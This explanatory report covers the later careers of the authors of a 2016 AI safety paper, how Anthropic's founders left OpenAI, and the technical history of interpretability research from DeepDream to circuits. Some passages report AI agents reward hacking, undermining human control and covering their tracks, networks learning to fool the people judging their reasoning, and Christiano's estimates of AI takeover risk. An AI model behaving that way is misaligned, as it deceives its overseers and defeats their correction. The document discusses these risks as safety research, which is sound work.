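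On 9 September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He also joined its safety and security committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the non-profit and the company. The Foundation, which is the better source on its own appointments, announced that he would join its board but be only a non-voting observer on the company's.

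Because of the appointment, he has to stay out of any government work at CAISI that involves OpenAI, and out of all model evaluations, which were the core of the job he first took there.

Christiano (2026) joined despite his concerns about OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave two main reasons for concern. The first was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. This is reward hacking, a problem discussed in the 2016 paper, by a system capable enough to resist correction. The second, which the 2016 paper did not discuss, was that AI may soon automate AI research and could speed up progress too much for safety work to keep pace.

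In that statement Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4 percent. Ten weeks later he said on a podcast that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft. He was speaking for himself, not for the board, and was still a board member in mid-November.

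### John Schulman

Schulman, a founder of OpenAI, was already there when the paper appeared and stayed until August 2024, more than eight and a half years. No other author has spent as long at one company. His best-known research is on reinforcement learning algorithms, and OpenAI used one of them, proximal policy optimization, for the last step of RLHF. This contributed to scalable oversight, though the algorithm works with any kind of reward.

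Schulman said he left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He stayed about six months. According to the encyclopedia entry *John Schulman*, he announced in February 2025 that he was joining Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's startup, where he is chief scientist. Such a short stay makes it hard to credit him with much of Anthropic's research, and he arrived more than three years after the company had set its direction.

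Thinking Machines develops AI models and tools for adapting them. Its first product, Tinker, lets researchers train existing models further, including by reinforcement learning. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reported that in November 2025 the company was seeking $5 billion from investors at a valuation of $50 billion, and that Schulman expected it to release its own models in 2026. Schulman may well work on safety there, but safety is not the company's main business.

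The encyclopedia entry dates from March 2026, and later evidence is less direct. That September, Patel (2026) introduced Schulman and two other guests in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* as researchers at "openish companies", without naming their employers. The description fits Thinking Machines and gives no reason to think Schulman has moved.

### Dandelion Mané

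The sixth author appears on the paper as Dan Mané and now uses the name Dandelion. Mané earned a philosophy degree from the University of Chicago in 2013 and joined Google Brain as a software engineer, not as a researcher. According to Protocol Labs' *Dandelion Mane*, their work at Google Brain combined data visualisation with machine learning. They created TensorBoard, the part of TensorFlow that charts a network's training progress.

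After Google, Mané went to Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet technology, and co-created SourceCred, a system that measures each person's contribution to an open-source project so that contributors can share its income. Their next known project was an art program made with the artist Tyler Hobbs in 2022. Toledo Museum of Art's *QQL* describes how users choose colours and patterns and the software generates a picture partly at random. Verse's *Tyler Hobbs & Dandelion Wist Mané*, a gallery biography, describes Mané as a software engineer, generative artist and fusion dancer.

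Mané seems to have returned to software for AI by 2025. Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarises programmers' contributions, attributes 11 months of work on Mirascope between February 2025 and February 2026 to a user called Dandelion. Mirascope is a library that lets programmers use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through similar commands. Dandelion is very probably Mané, because the username matches a GitHub account that displays TensorBoard and SourceCred among its projects. None of this work is on the five problems. The summary does not name an employer, and Mané's position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

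### Counting the authors

The table shows the six careers. A post counts as mainly safety work if most of it is studying or overseeing the safety of AI systems.

| Author | In June 2016 | On OpenAI's staff | On Anthropic's staff | Mainly safety work in 2026 | Later work on the five problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | 2016–2020 | 2021 on | Borderline | Scalable oversight, safe exploration |
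| Chris Olah | Google Brain | 2018–2020 | 2021 on | Yes | None as a main subject |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Dates unconfirmed | – | Yes | Reward hacking, distributional shift |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | 2017–2021 | – | Yes | Scalable oversight, reward hacking, distributional shift |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | 2015–2024 | 2024–2025 | No | Scalable oversight, through RLHF |
| Dandelion Mané | Google Brain | – | – | No | None known |

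Three of the six were at Google when the paper appeared, and five have worked at OpenAI. Three have worked at Anthropic, and two are still there. Three of the six still work mainly on safety. Amodei would be a fourth if running Anthropic counts as safety work. Its founders would surely say it does, but the company earns its money by building and selling AI models.

Most of these numbers are evidence against the claim that Google Brain's researchers carried the agenda forward. Steinhardt, Christiano and Schulman all went on to work on problems from the list, and their biographies mention no job at Google. Of the three authors from Google Brain, only Amodei clearly worked on those problems afterward. Olah built a field that the paper had barely covered, and Mané left safety research. Of the three authors who still work mainly on safety, only Olah came from Google.

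Most of the authors became colleagues only after writing the paper, at OpenAI. From 2018 to 2020 it employed Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Schulman at the same time, one more than Google Brain had when the paper came out. Steinhardt also worked at OpenAI, probably during those years given when he finished his doctorate, which would have briefly raised the number to five.

Anthropic's link to the paper is stronger through Google Brain than through OpenAI. The two authors who co-founded Anthropic and still work there led the paper, and both came from Google Brain. The only other author to work at Anthropic stayed for half a year. But the two co-founders worked at OpenAI between Google Brain and Anthropic, so their careers cannot show which of the two employers shaped the plans they brought with them.

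With only six people, a single different coauthor would also have changed the even split between Google and everyone else. That split partly reflects whom Amodei and Olah chose to ask, since they deliberately sought coauthors outside Google. If they had written the paper only with Google Brain colleagues, the same ideas would have appeared under Google names alone. Still, Christiano and Steinhardt contributed more than their reputations. The paper drew on essays that both had already written, and both were still working on its problems ten years later.

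## How former Google researchers came to found Anthropic

Anthropic's founders became a team at OpenAI. Three of the seven had worked at Google Brain, but probably never all at the same time. Google played no part in the disputes that led the group to leave OpenAI at the end of 2020. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's best-known recruit from Google Brain, opposed the group in some of those disputes.

### How the group formed

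The most detailed account of these years is a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so much of the account consists of private conversations that unnamed people recalled years later.

In early 2016 Brockman regularly visited the San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and Holden Karnofsky. One day Brockman, Amodei and Karnofsky argued about how to build AI. Brockman thought its makers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters such as the speed of progress. Years later, Brockman came to see this as a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei still joined OpenAI a few months after the argument, and he and Brockman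 stayed up late training AI agents to play video games.

Amodei started a safety team at OpenAI, and most of Anthropic's other founders came to work with it. Olah arrived from Google Brain in 2018. Amodei won over the physicist Jared Kaplan by showing him results from AI models until Kaplan agreed that the methods were very general. Kaplan seems to have helped recruit Sam McCandlish, another physicist. Jack Clark had met Amodei in 2015, when Clark was a reporter trying to interview him through Google's press office. Clark left journalism for AI the next year, despite warnings that it was the worst mistake of his life. Daniela Amodei came from Stripe, attracted by a non-profit with good people who seemed to be "a little bit of a mess".

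Tom Brown took a less direct route and seems to have worked at OpenAI before he went to Google. In the founders' conversation that Anthropic published, one of them remembers a colleague who had built "a good bubble" at OpenAI and wanted "to get Tom to come back". In another passage, a speaker who is almost certainly Brown, since he talks about his startups and his engineering, recalls asking in 2016 how to help with AI safety. Some people told him he would need to be very good at decision theory. OpenAI told him it could use an engineer, and he joined.

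At Google Brain, Brown worked with Olah, who left in 2018, and with the group led by Goodfellow, who returned to Google in March 2017. Brown was therefore probably there at some point in 2017 or 2018, after Amodei had left and between two periods at OpenAI. If so, OpenAI was rehiring a former employee when it hired him from Google Brain.

### A safety team that built large models

The founders' claim that the safety team did the scaling research fits the order of their projects fairly well. They worked together on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, then on the scaling laws, and then on GPT-3. One founder remembers using GPT-2 in an English airport to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that the results could have huge policy implications. The group then helped plan an unusually cautious release of the model. Daniela Amodei, who managed several of the technical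 teams, later urged her colleagues to set up a trust and safety operation, like the one she had run at Stripe, to deal with everyday misuse.

But by 2020 the group was much more than a safety team. Amodei was running OpenAI's main research project, GPT-3. Big Technology reports that the company gave him 50 to 60 percent of its computing power for the project, which was about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and cost tens of millions of dollars. The founders' statement is good evidence of why they wanted to build large models, but that work also produced the technology behind ChatGPT.

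### Disputes from 2017 to 2020

The first serious dispute was about dismissals. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20 percent of its 60 staff, including one person who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the dismissals were needlessly cruel.

That autumn an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and proposed selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered resigning.

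Musk left OpenAI in early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman agreed, but Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men that they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei and Sutskever had both come from Google Brain and both held senior research posts at OpenAI, but their shared background evidently did not make them allies.

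Other disputes were over credit and control of projects. Daniela Amodei was leading the language project with Alec Radford, the researcher who laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and she and her brother Dario kept Brockman off it. Dario Amodei was angry to learn in 2018 that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email is a rare piece of written evidence from the time, and it suggests that both his wish for recognition and his colleagues' complaints about his manner were real.

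A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, which they denied. Altman said he had heard it from another executive. Daniela Amodei called that executive into the room, but the executive knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said so. The Amodeis began shouting at him.

### The departure of December 2020

In late 2020, a group gathered around Amodei to form a company. Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

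In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) attributes the split partly to the founders' concern that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The memo fits that explanation, but it also shows that Amodei objected to how OpenAI balanced the two, not to selling products.

Amodei now talks mostly about the character of a company's leaders. He told Big Technology in 2025 that they "have to be trustworthy people", and that anyone working for leaders whose motives are insincere is "just contributing to something bad". Although he directed the training of OpenAI's models, he did not control when it released them, how it used them, whom it employed or how it presented itself. Clark said the group spent half its time trying to convince colleagues of its views and the other half working.

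In 2022 the Amodeis gave the Future of Life Institute a milder explanation: their shared bet on scaling and safety. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic have since become much worse. In early 2026 Dario Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff. His later remarks about OpenAI's leaders may accurately reflect what he thought in 2020, but he made them as the head of its main competitor.

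Some people at OpenAI saw Amodei's focus on safety as a way to take control of the company. They found his long memos heavy-handed and thought he was too keen on secrecy. Many other employees, like Amodei, saw the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to Daily Sabah's 2026 report *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company to Big Technology, saying that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had since become normal in the industry, "including at Anthropic". This is a fair point about Anthropic's later conduct but weaker evidence about the founders' motives in 2020, because they could have sincerely objected to choices that they later found hard to avoid.

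The suspicion that Amodei wanted control is partly right, since both of his conditions for staying were about power, but safety was not necessarily a pretext. Someone who believed that a careless release could do great harm would also badly want a say in releases. By late 2020 Amodei already had the title he had asked for, a promise of equal publicity and most of OpenAI's computing power, but he still left, so recognition alone was not enough to keep him.

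Another founder's account is more reliable on this point because that founder had less to gain from a struggle among executives. This founder recalls, in the conversation that Anthropic published, being "pretty reluctant" to leave, doubting that more AI laboratories would be good for the world, and arguing for a long time that the group should start a non-profit and do only safety research. The founder went along partly out of trust in the Amodeis. Safety was therefore the main consideration for at least one member of the group, who saw in it reasons both to leave and to hesitate.

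Sworn testimony has so far not settled why Amodei left OpenAI. In a deposition made public in 2025, Sutskever discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. The merger could have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Sutskever said that Anthropic was initially excited by the idea, according to Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Daily Sabah cites a more recent deposition in which a former OpenAI executive said the board had considered the merger "extremely briefly". The testimony does show that OpenAI's directors still took Amodei seriously as a leader three years after he left.

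### The seven founders

Reports give different numbers for the departure from OpenAI because some count everyone who left, not only the founders. Hagey and Jin count the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others. The number of founders is more certain. Daniela Amodei spoke in 2022 of an original team of seven from OpenAI. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its October filing to sell shares to the public, identifies her and her brother as co-founders. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the same filing that seven co-founders hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. The filing is strong evidence because a company has legal reasons to get such figures right.

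InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026) names all seven founders. An investment firm's website is a weak source by itself, but the founders' published conversation supports the list. The speakers mention Dario, Daniela, Chris, Jared, Sam and Tom by name, and the seventh is a former journalist, who must be Clark. Some other lists add Benjamin Mann, an early employee who also came from OpenAI.

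| Founder | Job and time at Google Brain | Other earlier work | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Senior research scientist, ten months (2015–2016) | Biophysics; Baidu | Vice president of research |
| Chris Olah | Intern, then research scientist, about three years (2015–2018) | – | Led interpretability research |
| Tom Brown | Technical staff, probably within 2017–2018 | Startups | Led the engineering of GPT-3 |
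| Daniela Amodei | None known | International development; Stripe | Vice president of safety and policy |
| Jack Clark | None known | Journalism | Policy |
| Jared Kaplan | None known | Physics professor | Scaling research |
| Sam McCandlish | None known | Physics | Scaling research |

Three of Anthropic's seven founders were Google Brain alumni, and all seven were former OpenAI employees, though Kaplan's position is slightly unclear. He recalls that he could have gone on being a physics professor when Anthropic started, so he may not have depended on OpenAI for his living as the others did.

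The three founders from Google Brain matter disproportionately because they include the chief executive and the head of interpretability research. But Amodei spent about four and a half years at OpenAI, more than five times as long as at Google Brain. He and Brown probably never overlapped at Google, so Olah is probably the only founder who worked there with both of the others. Olah and Amodei had also met before either worked at Google. The phrase "former Google researchers" accurately describes part of the founding team, but it is misleading as an account of how the team came together.

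Google later became a large investor in Anthropic. It held 13.4 percent of the company when the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a stake worth about $147 billion at the offering price, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Google had paid roughly $33 billion for the stake, and its shares carry no voting rights.

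## Interpretability research at Google Brain, 2015 to 2018

Chris Olah's interpretability research began at Google Brain and grew out of DeepDream, a 2015 program that filled photographs with dogs and eyes. By 2018 the research had become a way to study individual parts of a network and their effect on its decisions. Google Brain deserves only part of the credit, because researchers in Montreal had published the basic idea in 2009 and the engineer who wrote DeepDream worked elsewhere in Google.

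Most of this work studied GoogLeNet, an image network that Google researchers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever". It is a stack of layers, each made of many units that respond to patterns in the layer below. A unit's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds. Early layers detect edges and textures, and later ones detect things like ears and snouts. Training produces these detectors without anyone programming them, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one detects.

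### DeepDream

Alexander Mordvintsev joined Google's Zurich office in 2014, according to Google Arts & Culture. His team worked on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. In Miller's account, *DeepDream*, Google let engineers spend a fifth of their time on side projects, and Mordvintsev used his to study neural networks. Unable to sleep in the early hours of 18 May 2015, he wrote the DeepDream program and posted some of its images on an internal website. It was still afternoon in California, where colleagues shared them widely.

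Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights. DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The program runs a photograph through the network up to a chosen layer, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect that layer's activations, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises them. Then it repeats the process with the new image. The quantity it raises is

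L(x) = Σ aᵢ(x)²

where x is the image and aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i in the layer. The slope of aᵢ² is 2aᵢ times the slope of aᵢ, so a unit with an activation of 3 pulls on the image three times as hard as an equally sensitive unit with an activation of 1. Faint resemblances therefore grow. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the first step makes it look more like one, which activates the bird units further. The original network had trained mostly on pictures of animals, so animals appeared everywhere.

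Olah heard Mordvintsev give a talk about the results and dropped his other projects to join in. He used the method to generate images of single classes, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), Google's announcement that June, showed that one network's images of dumbbells always included a muscular arm. The three researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm. The images revealed a mistake that could easily be missed by looking only at the network's score on ordinary test photographs.

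Two weeks later, Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code, and artists began using it. Olah later said the attention came too early to help the research, because the team did not yet understand what it had found. He compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass that someone must have noticed before anyone built a microscope.

### How Olah came to Google without a degree

Olah told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he left university in Toronto to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. A court acquitted the man. In 2012 Olah won a Thiel Fellowship, which paid him $100,000 to work on his own projects instead of studying. He spent about a year on software for 3D printers. Holden Karnofsky told him over dinner with Dario Amodei that the project didn't seem valuable but would teach him useful skills.

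Olah then moved to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah wrote to laboratories asking to visit, and spent a week on one email to Yoshua Bengio, who accepted him as a doctoral student, but Olah did not take the place. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. Google Brain had about 30 people at the time, some with children Olah's age.

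The podcast's host said Olah spent four years at Google Brain. Since Olah moved to OpenAI in 2018, he would have started in 2014, a year earlier than Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Olah's own guess of five or six years is too long to fit between the fellowship and his move to OpenAI.

Olah describes his colleagues as generous with their time and says they let an intern work mostly on a question that very few people were studying. He said this in 2021, after he had joined a competitor, which makes it good evidence of Google Brain's support.

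### Feature visualization

DeepDream strengthened whatever a whole layer responded to. Activation maximization generates an image for a single unit to show what that unit responds to. Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and two colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the method in 2009. Researchers at Oxford used it in 2013 to generate images representing whole classes, and in 2015 an Oxford team reconstructed images from a network's inner layers, work that Mordvintsev built on. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) includes a timeline of ten earlier works, six of them led by researchers outside Google.

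The method looks for the image

x\* = argmax [a(x) − λP(x)]

where argmax means "the x that makes this largest", a(x) is the unit's activation, P(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how much that matters. The program starts from noise and climbs towards x\* in small steps, as DeepDream does.

Without a penalty (λ = 0), the result is mostly fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a person. These images are related to adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to fool a network. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand the noise, but thought part of it came from the way networks shrink an image between layers. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it counts pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. The calculation then changes some pixels more than their neighbours,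 which produces a checkerboard pattern.

A frequency penalty acts on the noise directly. One version subtracts λP from the activation, where P is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of six black (0) or white (1) pixels, the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 have P = 5, while the single edge 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has P = 1. If the stripes give an activation of 12 and the edge gives 9, the stripes score higher without a penalty, but with λ = 1 the edge scores 8 and the stripes score 7. The penalty can't distinguish noise from real detail, so it also suppresses stripes when the unit being visualized detects them.

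Random shifts reduce noise, which depends on exact pixel alignment. At each of 2,560 steps, the program moved the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again. An ear still looks like an ear after these changes, but the noise loses its effect.

The third remedy, and by the authors' account probably their main technical contribution, was a better parameterization, meaning a different set of numbers to describe the image. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the strengths of waves that add up to the image, from broad gradations to fine grain. Natural photographs contain much more of the broad waves, so the program writes the strength of wave f as

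strength = s_f × z_f

where s_f is its usual strength in photographs and z_f is the number the program adjusts. A simple climbing step then changes the wave in proportion to s_f². A fine wave that is usually a tenth as strong as a broad one therefore grows a hundred times more slowly under the same pull. (The authors used an optimiser that evens out step sizes, which would have made the difference closer to tenfold.) Fine detail can still form if the unit consistently favours it. Mordvintsev had found that a similar adjustment improved the images dramatically, and Olah worked out why. Later methods went further. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes one, MaCo, that fixes every wave at its average strength and adjusts only where its peaks fall.

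Other researchers had produced more realistic pictures by searching only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate photographs. Olah and colleagues avoided this method because a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the second network.

"Feature Visualization" (2017) showed that a clear image generated to activate a unit in a neural network can still be misleading about what the unit detects. One such image looked like the top of a dog's head. When Chris Olah and his coauthors generated several images at once and optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur. Real photographs that activated the unit confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and the researchers concluded that single units may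 not be the right parts to study. That problem shaped Olah's later work on circuits at OpenAI.

### From units to decisions

Feature visualization can show that a unit detects floppy ears but not whether the ears affected the network's answer. Attribution measures how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined the two. They estimated a unit's contribution to a class as

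contribution = a × ∂y/∂a

where a is the unit's activation, y is the network's score for the class, and ∂y/∂a is how fast the score rises as the activation does. Suppose the floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4. If each extra point of activation adds 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and takes 0.25 from the score for "tiger cat", the unit contributes 2 to the first and −1 to the second. Instead of a unit number, the reader sees the unit's image beside these contributions. In Google's announcement of the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) called the result "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks".

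The formula is exact only where the score depends linearly on the activations. If the score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, it is 6, but the formula credits each unit with 6, a total of 12. The paper acknowledged that such interactions could make attribution unreliable. It argued that attribution was sound between neighbouring layers, where the connections are nearly linear, and that in the authors' experience it also worked well for the later layers. It reported no measurement to support the claim about later layers.

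A network also has too many units for anyone to inspect one by one, so the researchers used a standard statistical method to combine units that were active together into a few groups. The groups are easier to interpret but leave out some information, and they have to be worked out again for each new image.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* connected this work to AI safety more clearly than the 2016 paper had. It suggested that people could judge a network's reasons as well as its answers, and use those judgements in training. It also warned that a network trained this way might learn to make its reasons look good and fool the people judging them. The acknowledgements thanked Amodei, Christiano and Tom Brown for conversations about interpretability and safety, and Corrado and Dean for a supportive environment at Google Brain.

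According to the published credits, Mordvintsev built the first displays in 2015, and Olah added attribution in 2017. Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher, made most of the final versions, and Shan Carter helped with their design. Ludwig Schubert, Mordvintsev and Olah wrote most of Lucid, the software library that Google released so that others could make such images.

### Distill

Both articles appeared in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah helped found. He thought many fields suffer from "research debt", a buildup of poor explanations and half-finished ideas that newcomers have to work through before they can contribute. *Distill* published articles as web pages with interactive diagrams. The 80,000 Hours podcast dates the journal to 2018, but in 2016 the journal had already published an article on checkerboard patterns by Olah and two colleagues.

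The format suited research whose results were mostly pictures. A printed paper has room for only a few examples, usually the best ones, while *Feature Visualization* had an appendix showing every channel of GoogLeNet. A channel is a set of units that look for the same pattern at different places in the image. Readers could use the appendix to check whether the paper's examples were unusually clear.

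*Distill* also published the reviewers' reports. Because Olah could not properly oversee the review of his own articles, Ian Goodfellow, by then back at Google, handled the first, and Justin Gilmer, who had worked with Google's Been Kim on interpretability, handled the second. The process was still not independent of Olah's colleagues.

After a few years at Google, Olah wanted to build a group for his own kind of interpretability research and share results publicly as they came, which also contributed to his departure. He says his manager and Dean were "really incredibly supportive", and that all three agreed Google probably wasn't the best place for this. He doesn't explain why, but his account suggests that Google was more willing to support him as an individual researcher than to build a laboratory around his plan.

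### Been Kim's concept activation vectors

Kim, who stayed at Google, pursued a method that tests whether a network uses a concept chosen by a person. Olah's method instead starts with a unit in the network and looks for its meaning. Kim and colleagues called their method testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

To test whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, the researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records one layer's activations. A simple classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction across that boundary, from "random" towards "striped". For each zebra photograph x, the researcher calculates

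S(x) = ∇y(x) · v

which is how fast the zebra score y rises when the layer's activations move slightly in the direction of v. The final result is the share of photographs for which S is positive. If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebras, the score is 0.8. The researcher repeats the test with different random pictures to rule out a result that arose by chance.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) contrasts TCAV with methods that highlight important pixels. Highlighting can show which parts of a photograph of a doctor a network relied on, but not whether it relied on the person being a woman. TCAV can test that directly, on a network that someone else has already trained. But it can only test concepts that someone thinks of, while feature visualization can reveal unexpected detectors.

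### Does a striking image show what a unit does?

Olah and colleagues argued that generated images had one advantage over photographs, because they separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. A unit that detects dogs' eyes will respond to photographs of whole dogs, but its generated image may contain only eyes. Critics objected that a generated image can be striking without showing how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

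In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well generated images help people predict what activates a neural network. Participants saw either generated images or real photographs that strongly activated part of GoogLeNet, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were right 82 percent of the time with generated images and 92 percent with real photographs, while guessing would give 50 percent. In a second experiment, the gap grew to 72 versus 91 percent. Generated images that Olah's team had picked for their clarity did not do significantly better than randomly selected ones.

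This test arguably favoured photographs, since participants had to judge photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered different parts of the same photograph and asked 323 people online which version would activate the unit more. People who saw generated images as a guide were right about 67 percent of the time, no better than people who saw photographs as a guide. Those who saw neither were right 60 percent of the time, and choosing the version that left the main object visible scored 63 percent.

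These results are strong evidence against the claim that generated images give people special insight into causes. They are weaker evidence about how useful the images are in research, because participants spent only seconds on each answer, while a researcher can study one unit for weeks and compare several kinds of evidence.

A more basic criticism came partly from Google. Kim was a joint senior author of *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), for which the researchers altered a network so that its generated images showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on real photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They also found that, in roughly the first two thirds of an unaltered GoogLeNet's layers, the activations for a generated image of a class were no more similar to those for real photographs of that class than the activations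 for photographs of other classes were.

Geirhos and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why this can happen. Knowing where a function is highest gives little information about its other values. Between 0 and 1, both f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰ are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is only about 0.12. Someone who knew only the two extremes could not tell a unit that responds to many inputs from one that responds to almost none. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same problem affects neural networks in general, and advised researchers to use feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a theory about it.

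Olah and his coauthors had anticipated part of this criticism. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself. In 2018 they said they had also checked photographs that activated a unit to different degrees, and argued that a detector can be worth studying even if it sometimes misfires. In 2021 Olah told 80,000 Hours that networks are "very easy to misunderstand", which was one reason he had turned to parts small enough to check thoroughly. His position is close to the critics' advice, but his claim that generated images isolate causes has held up less well.

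Researchers still use the method for exploration. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied it to a model that predicts brain activity. The images grew more complex from one visual area to the next, as neuroscientists would expect. But for a face-selective area, the predicted response to the generated image was about four times the predicted response to a real photograph of a face, so the image was an exaggerated stimulus rather than a typical example.

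## How the interpretability work changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Feature visualization could suggest what a unit in a network detects, but not how the network computes it. In 2018, the year he moved from Google to OpenAI, Olah began trying to work that out from the network's weights. Over the next eight years he and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic switched from image networks to language models and stopped treating the single unit as the natural thing to study. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that fully explaining a network was no longer its main focus.

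### Activation atlases

Olah kept working with Google after he left. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped what whole layers of GoogLeNet respond to. Shan Carter, then a software engineer at Google, ran most of the experiments, and Olah contributed technical work and writing. The article appeared in *Distill*, and Carter (2019) announced it on Google's research blog as a collaboration with "colleagues at OpenAI".

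The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations for a random patch of each. An algorithm then placed similar sets of activations close together on a flat map. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each square and generated an image for each average. One map shows animal heads, followed by fur, legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and open water.

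Each image therefore represents a combination of units. To generate it, the program looks for an image that maximises

score = (h · v) × cosⁿθ

where v is the target combination, h is the set of activations that the image produces, θ is the angle between the two, and n sets how much the angle matters. Suppose v has length 1. One image produces activations of length 10 at 60 degrees to v, so h · v is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Another produces activations of length 4 pointing exactly along v, so h · v is 4. If n = 0, the first image scores higher, although most of what it activates lies outside the target. If n = 1, the scores are 2.5 and 4, and the better match wins.

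One square on the map for "great white shark" looked like a baseball. The researchers guessed that a single detector responded to both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network switched to the predicted class about two times in five. The maps evidently helped people make correct predictions, though the team chose promising patches and tested only one network.

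An atlas shows which combinations of activations are common, but not how the network builds them. The researchers could also learn little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

### Circuits in an image network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned to the connections between units, which they called neurons. The essay opened the Circuits thread and made three claims that they described as speculative:

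- Features are the fundamental parts of a network. Each one corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

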